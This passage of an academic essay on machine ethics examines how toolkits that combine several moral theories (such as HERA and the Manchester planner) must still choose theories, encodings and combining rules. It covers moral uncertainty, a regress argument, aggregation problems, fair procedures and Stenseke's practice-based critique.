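Tests like these can show that a module applies its theory correctly, but not which theory a robot should follow. Designers of multi-theory reasoners often say they don't have to answer that question, and there is a good case for their view. A programmer can work out what utilitarianism and double effect imply about a lie without believing either theory, and leave somebody else to decide which modules to use.

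Tolmeijer and colleagues describe systems in which whoever sets the system up for actual use chooses among the theories. Kolker and colleagues leave the choice to the stakeholders who must approve a system before deployment, such as its owners, regulators or the people it affects. These people have to live with the system's decisions, so they have a better claim to choose than a programmer at a university. If they change their minds, the programmer can swap a module without rebuilding the rest.

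The argument shows that the programmer doesn't have to pick a theory, but someone else still does. A care home that buys the robot must either load one theory's module or adopt a rule for combining several. Whether this improves on a robot with one theory depends on why anyone wanted several theories.

### Three different reasons

One reason to use several theories is uncertainty about which is true. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) argue that nearly everyone should be less sure of their moral views than they are, because ethics is difficult, equally thoughtful and well-read people disagree about it, and people are generally overconfident. In the research they cite, people who said they were 98% certain of something were wrong about 30% of the time. Anyone who builds a single theory into a robot should therefore accept that it could be the wrong one.

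Another reason comes from the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that there are several basic duties, such as keeping promises, repaying kindness and not harming others. Each duty counts whenever it applies, none always outranks the rest, and people have to judge which matters most in the circumstances. On this view, using several principles need not reflect doubt about which theory is correct, because the correct theory contains several principles.

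The remaining reason for using several theories is respect for people who disagree. The residents of a care home, for example, have different moral views, and it may be wrong to impose one group's theory on the others even if that theory is true.

These reasons have different consequences. If it became certain that it was morally permissible for the care robot to lie to Mr Smith about the junkyard, a designer who used several theories only because of uncertainty could drop every theory that forbids the lie. A designer who wanted to respect the residents would still have to listen to those who object. For a follower of Ross, the duty not to lie would still count against the lie even though other duties outweighed it, and the robot might owe Mr Smith an apology.

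Ross's view also fits these toolkits poorly. For Ross, a duty counts for or against an action, whereas HERA's double-effect module returns a final verdict. MedEthEx is the closest match among the systems described earlier, since it weighs several duties within a single theory.

Researchers often shift between two reasons for using several theories, moral disagreement and moral uncertainty, without saying so. Bogosian (2017), in *Implementation of Moral Uncertainty in Intelligent Machines*, argues from the widespread disagreement between approaches to moral philosophy that designers should make machines fundamentally uncertain about morality. Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021), in *Computer Says I Don’t Know*, sort the members of a society into a few classes with distinct moral preferences and use these classes to represent an AI system's moral uncertainty.

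The share of people who hold a moral view isn't the probability that the view is correct. If 30% of residents think the robot is allowed to lie, it doesn't follow that there is a 30% chance they are right. Disagreement can be a reason for doubt, as MacAskill and his co-authors argue, but how much doubt depends on how well informed the people who disagree are. Giving those residents 30% of the influence could still be fair, but fairness is a separate justification from uncertainty.

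### The choices that remain

Whatever the reason for using several theories, someone has to make the choices in this table. For each choice, the table gives a result that depends on it, taken from one of the systems or from a calculation on that system.

| Choice | A result that depends on it |
|---|---|
| Which theories to include | Entering utilitarianism twice makes Hal steal the insulin instead of waiting |
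| How to encode each theory | One reading of Kant's rule permits pulling the lever and the other forbids it |
| What is good, and how good | In the medical dilemma, act utilitarianism picks Gamma for helpfulness and Alpha for the right to life |
| How to divide up the consequences | Splitting one death into two possible deaths lets the crew refrain under the Pareto principle |
| What counts as a cause | Do-no-harm objects to throwing the biggest person overboard under the NESS test, but not under the but-for test |
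| What the agent intends | Bob may give Alice flowers only if her happiness is one of his goals |
| How to treat doing nothing | Under double effect, refraining in the trolley case is "not applicable" in HERA's 2017 version and forbidden in its planning version |
| How to combine the verdicts | Hal steals the insulin if his welfare ranks above Carla's and waits if hers ranks above his |

Several of these choices look technical, so people may not notice that they are moral choices. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that a program could measure utility with an established measure of health or a broader idea of well-being, and that the choice can change the outcome.

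In a less obvious example, Kolker and colleagues exclude policies that act at random from the Manchester planner, partly because randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions. Some philosophers disagree. John Taurek defended tossing a coin to decide whether to save one person or five, so that everyone has an equal chance. The planner rules out this option before it applies any theory, so it cannot choose it however the theories are ranked.

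Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, show how much the outcome depends on the combining rule alone. In their example, a program must decide whether to remove a social media post that contains "Napalm Girl", the famous photograph of a naked child fleeing an attack in the Vietnam War. They mark how each consideration bears on removing the post and on keeping it.

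| Consideration | Remove the post | Leave it online |
|---|---|---|
| The photo shows a naked child | good | bad |
| The photo is in the public domain | neutral | good |
| The photo is a historical document | bad | good |

If the program counts the good marks, leaving the post online wins two to one. If an option needs at least two good marks to be permissible, only leaving the post online is permissible. But if a single bad mark rules an option out, neither option is permissible.

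They also try a rule that scores each option by its most decisive consideration. They count the photo's historical importance against removing it and the child's nakedness against leaving it online, so the options tie. This version of the rule is odd because it uses a different consideration for each option. If the child's nakedness decided both scores, the program would remove the post, and if historical importance decided both, it would leave it online.

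Baum and Slavkovik conclude that choosing a combining rule is itself a moral decision. They direct this mainly at researchers who hope to avoid moral theory by having machines follow the public's combined preferences. In their view, that approach only moves the moral questions elsewhere, and often hides them inside a trained model. A toolkit with separate modules has the advantage that anyone can read its combining rule.

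### The regress argument

If a combining rule is a moral choice, it seems to need the same kind of justification as a theory. This leads to a regress:

1. When the modules disagree, a robot that must act needs a rule for combining their verdicts.
2. The rule determines what the robot should do, but the theories themselves don't recommend it. A utilitarian wants the robot to maximise utility, not an average of utility and something else.
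3. People disagree about combining rules too.
4. If disagreement is a good reason not to pick one theory, it is also a good reason not to pick one combining rule. The designer then needs a rule for combining the rules, and so on.

The best-known rules for combining ethical theories don't avoid this choice, because they aren't neutral between the theories. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, points out that you can't just put your moral uncertainty into expected utility theory, because according to many moral theories you should not always maximise expected utility.

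Suppose the bystander in the trolley case has a credence of 0.6 in deontology and 0.4 in utilitarianism. Under a rule that follows the more probable theory, the bystander should refrain from throwing the switch. Maximising expected choiceworthiness, with Ecoffet and Lehman's scores, gives throwing it a one-point advantage. A designer who is torn between the two rules might want to weigh them against each other, but the first rule assigns no points to compare with that advantage. The rules therefore lack a common scale, just as the theories did.

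### Replies from the study of moral uncertainty

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord list this regress among five objections to their project. Part of their answer to such worries is that "ought" has two levels. The first is what you ought to do according to a theory such as utilitarianism, and the second is what you ought to do when you are unsure about the first. A combining rule belongs to the second level, so it doesn't compete with the theories.

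In one example, a doctor named Susan has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. Susan thinks a chimpanzee's welfare is equally likely to matter as much as a human's or not to matter at all.

| | Anne's welfare | Charlotte's welfare | Value if only humans matter | Value if both matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
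| Split the drug | 49 | 49 | 49 | 98 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Splitting the drug is slightly wrong according to both views, but either of the other options could be extremely wrong, so it seems reckless not to split it. Susan doesn't become less confident in either view when she decides that she ought to split the drug, so she must be using "ought" in a different sense from the sense it has in those views.

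This is a convincing reply to step 2 of the regress, but the same example causes trouble for toolkits like HERA. If a robot in Susan's position averages the values, splitting wins with 73.5 against 50 for each alternative. If it keeps only each view's ranking and applies the Borda count, all three options tie. If it keeps only "permissible" and "forbidden", splitting comes last, because both views forbid it. MacAskill and his co-authors would use the Borda count for theories that return only these two labels. They wouldn't use it here, because Susan's views supply numbers, but a robot that stored only HERA-style verdicts would have discarded those numbers.

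They also suggest that the second-level "ought" could be a matter of rationality. A conscientious person wants to do what is right and cares more about avoiding serious wrongs than minor ones. In their example, Jane can order foie gras or a vegetarian risotto and would enjoy them equally. She doubts that animal welfare matters morally but isn't sure. The risotto is the better choice if animal welfare matters and no worse if it doesn't, so ordering it is rational. If a rule for combining theories is also a rule of rationality, it may not need a moral justification.

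Jane's case is easy because neither view gives her a reason to prefer the foie gras. The lie to Mr Smith is harder because HERA's utilitarian module requires it and double effect forbids it. The rational choice then depends on how serious each wrong would be. A person can use their own preferences to compare the two, but a robot has only the preferences that somebody gave it. The designer therefore still has to make a moral judgment about how much worse one wrong is than the other.

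Neither account rules out uncertainty about the second-level rule itself. Some philosophers stop the regress by holding that at least one norm applies to everyone whatever they believe, for example that you should do what you believe you ought to do. They may well be right, but a utilitarian can likewise hold that utilitarianism applies to everyone, including people who doubt it. Others argue that going up the levels eventually leads to a settled answer under certain conditions, one of which is that each action has a numerical score for how choiceworthy it is. Yes-or-no modules don't supply these scores.

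Bogosian argues that building moral uncertainty into machines efficiently resolves common obstacles to implementing moral philosophy. This lets a machine act without a settled theory, but somebody still chooses its credence in each theory, and that choice can determine what the machine does. With Ecoffet and Lehman's scores for five people on the main track, a machine that maximises expected choiceworthiness throws the switch if its credence in utilitarianism is above 0.2 and refrains if it is below.

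In practice, the regress ends when someone finishes the program. The argument therefore shows that designers can't avoid making a moral choice, but it doesn't show that all choices are equally good. Susan has good reason to split the drug even if she can't justify her decision rule at every level of the regress.

### Fair procedures

A different reply is that a combining rule can be legitimate without being correct. People who lose an election usually accept the result because everyone had a vote, even if they think the majority was wrong. Baum and Slavkovik connect this idea with the political philosopher John Rawls and with a recent proposal by Gabriel and Keeling to derive principles for AI from fair deliberation. If the residents of a care home agree on a procedure that permits the lie, the lie can be legitimate even if nobody knows whether utilitarianism is true.

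The best reply for designers who want to respect disagreement is that their procedure requires a much smaller moral commitment than a full ethical theory does. People who will never agree about Kant's ethics can still agree that everyone affected should have a say.

Combining people's views still requires commitments about who has standing, how to find out what people think, and how to combine their answers, as Baum and Slavkovik list. In the care home, somebody has to decide whether Mr Smith's family gets a vote, whether to ask about lying in general or only about this lie, and whether one resident can veto it. A fair vote can also have an unfair result, for example if the residents permit lies only to people with severe dementia, who couldn't take part in the vote. Most people would want to limit such results, and the limit needs its own moral argument.

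No procedure will satisfy every reasonable requirement. Stenseke (2025), in *How to build nice robots*, applies Arrow's theorem to machine ethics and concludes that any moral machine will conflict with somebody's reasonable assumptions. Stenseke adds that this is no reason to give up, since the theorem doesn't show that people would be better off without voting.

The reply also does little for designers who use several theories because they are unsure which is true, since a fair vote can produce a false answer. And someone has to run the procedure. The Manchester planner takes a single ranking of theories as input, so if Hal and Carla each rank their own welfare first, people outside the program have to decide whose ranking to enter.

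### Programs that only report verdicts

A program that reports each module's verdict and leaves the decision to a person has no combining rule, so the regress argument does not apply to it. HERA can work this way. Someone still has to make the other seven choices in the table of remaining choices, though, and the person who reads the verdicts may not know that anybody made those choices.

The reader could also pick whichever theory permits what they already wanted to do. This would have been easy in the 2018 version of the medical dilemma. A hospital could guard against this by requiring staff to commit to a principle before they see any results, but then either the hospital or each member of staff would have to choose a theory.

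Some decisions, like the one in the trolley case, can't wait for a person to make them, so the robot still needs a rule for combining the theories. Tolmeijer and colleagues discuss the view that machines shouldn't act on their own where people disagree about what is most ethical. They object that deciding not to act is also a moral decision, and that it gives up benefits such as the reduction in accidents that autonomous cars could bring.

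### When agreement counts as evidence

Even if every HERA module permits an action, that verdict may be wrong, because the modules share a description of the situation and often a set of utilities, and an error in either can affect all of them at once. One of the candidate models in the "cake or death" example gives three deaths a utility of +3 and a cake a utility of −1. In that model, the utilitarian, double-effect and Pareto modules all permit killing three people and forbid baking the cake.

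Do-no-harm would permit the killing as well, because death isn't a bad consequence in that model. Adding more modules that use the same numbers wouldn't help, since none of them would provide an independent check on those numbers.

HERA's Kantian module is somewhat more independent, because the modeller enters separately whether death affects people for better or worse. If the +3 was a typing error, that entry could reveal it. But if the modeller believed that deaths were good, both entries would probably contain the same mistake.

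Agreement among the modules would be better evidence if several people modelled the case without seeing each other's models, and the modules agreed on every model. When the modules agree on a single model, that shows only that the verdict for that model doesn't depend on which of those modules you use.

A more ambitious argument is that the theories themselves converge. Stenseke draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that the best versions of Kant's ethics, Scanlon's contractualism, and rule consequentialism (the family that includes rule utilitarianism) support the same principles. Parfit compared their supporters to people climbing the same mountain from different sides. Stenseke adds that disagreement looks more common than it is, because people tend to call a situation "moral" only when their intuitions conflict, and so overlook the many ordinary situations in which every theory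 would recommend the same thing.

The point about ordinary occasions seems right, and it is encouraging for the use of robots in ordinary work. Parfit's claim is controversial, as Stenseke acknowledges. It also gives HERA less support than it may seem to, because HERA's utilitarian module judges individual acts and so isn't one of the theories Parfit tried to unite. If Parfit was right, the best toolkit would also contain one theory in three forms.

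A blog post from the Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics (2020) in Uppsala describes a more modest proposal by the philosopher John-Stewart Gordon. Robots would be bound by a list of things that different moral theories agree they must not do, and could balance the theories in various ways within those limits. This would prevent many terrible results without settling every dispute. But act utilitarianism doesn't forbid any kind of act outright, since it permits even killing if every alternative is worse. Its supporters could therefore accept the list as a useful safeguard, but not as part of their theory.

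### Theories without a module

A toolkit offers a choice only among the theories it contains, so leaving a theory out is also a decision about it. In a system that assigns credences to theories, a missing theory has a credence of zero. In a system meant to respect disagreement, the missing theory's supporters have no say.

Virtue ethics is the most obvious gap. Tolmeijer and colleagues explain that observers can't tell whether an agent is virtuous from its actions alone, because its reasons matter too. A machine could imitate a virtuous person, but somebody would have to choose which person. They mention the response that every virtue has a matching principle, so a ban on lying could stand in for honesty. This seems too simple for a virtue like courage, which requires a firefighter to enter some burning buildings and stay out of others. Stenseke has instead built learning agents based on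 virtue ethics and tested them in a simulation where they share a limited resource.

Care ethics, which focuses on relationships, has no module either. In care ethics, whether it is permissible to tell Mr Smith something could depend on whether the speaker is his daughter, a stranger or a robot, even if the words and results are the same. HERA's models can record that a lie affects Mr Smith, but not the liar's relationship to him.

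Non-Western traditions are missing as well. Confucian ethics gives people different duties as parents, children, rulers and friends. Ubuntu, a tradition from southern Africa, holds that people become persons through their relations with others. A programmer could add variables for roles and relationships, but a module called "Confucian" would have the same problems of faithful encoding as HERA's Kantian module, and probably fewer specialists could notice mistakes.

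Particularism is harder to include. Tolmeijer and colleagues describe particularists as thinking that moral rules are at best rules of thumb, and that a feature that matters in one situation may not matter in another. A module applies a fixed test to every situation, so no module can represent this view. A designer who uses modules has therefore already sided with those who think general principles can settle moral questions.

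### Stenseke's criticism

Stenseke's main objection would apply even if everyone agreed on one theory. In a thought experiment, a community whose members all accept the same theory asks a team of engineers for a moral machine. The team must still interpret the theory, turn it into a way of making decisions, write the algorithm, and make it work in a particular environment. Each step allows several reasonable choices, so the engineers could agree with the community about the theory and its role in decisions and still build a robot that doesn't reflect the community's morality. Developers of a toolkit with eight theories have to go through these steps for each theory.

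Stenseke also argues that people can use moral theories well only because they can reflect on their principles, imagine how others see a situation, and notice when a different kind of consideration matters more. A fictional robot called KantBot lacks these abilities. It never lies, so it ruins every surprise party. Giving KantBot a second theory wouldn't be enough, because it would also have to recognise that a surprise party is a good time to use that theory.

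Stenseke recommends starting from a practice, such as elderly care, instead of a theory. Designers would first ask whether it is right to hand a particular decision to a machine, then work out which norms the practice already has and which abilities a machine needs to follow them. If existing methods can't meet these requirements, designers should build something else. This also narrows the disagreement, because people who will never agree on a theory may still agree on what a robot should do in the few situations it will face.

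The criticism applies more strongly to a robot that acts on HERA's verdicts than to a researcher who uses HERA to compare theories. A researcher can recognise when a principle gives a silly answer, and may learn from it. Starting from a practice also leaves some moral questions open, because a profession's norms can be mistaken and its members can disagree about them. If carers disagree about whether to tell comforting lies to people with dementia, the designer of a care robot still has to decide whose view to follow.
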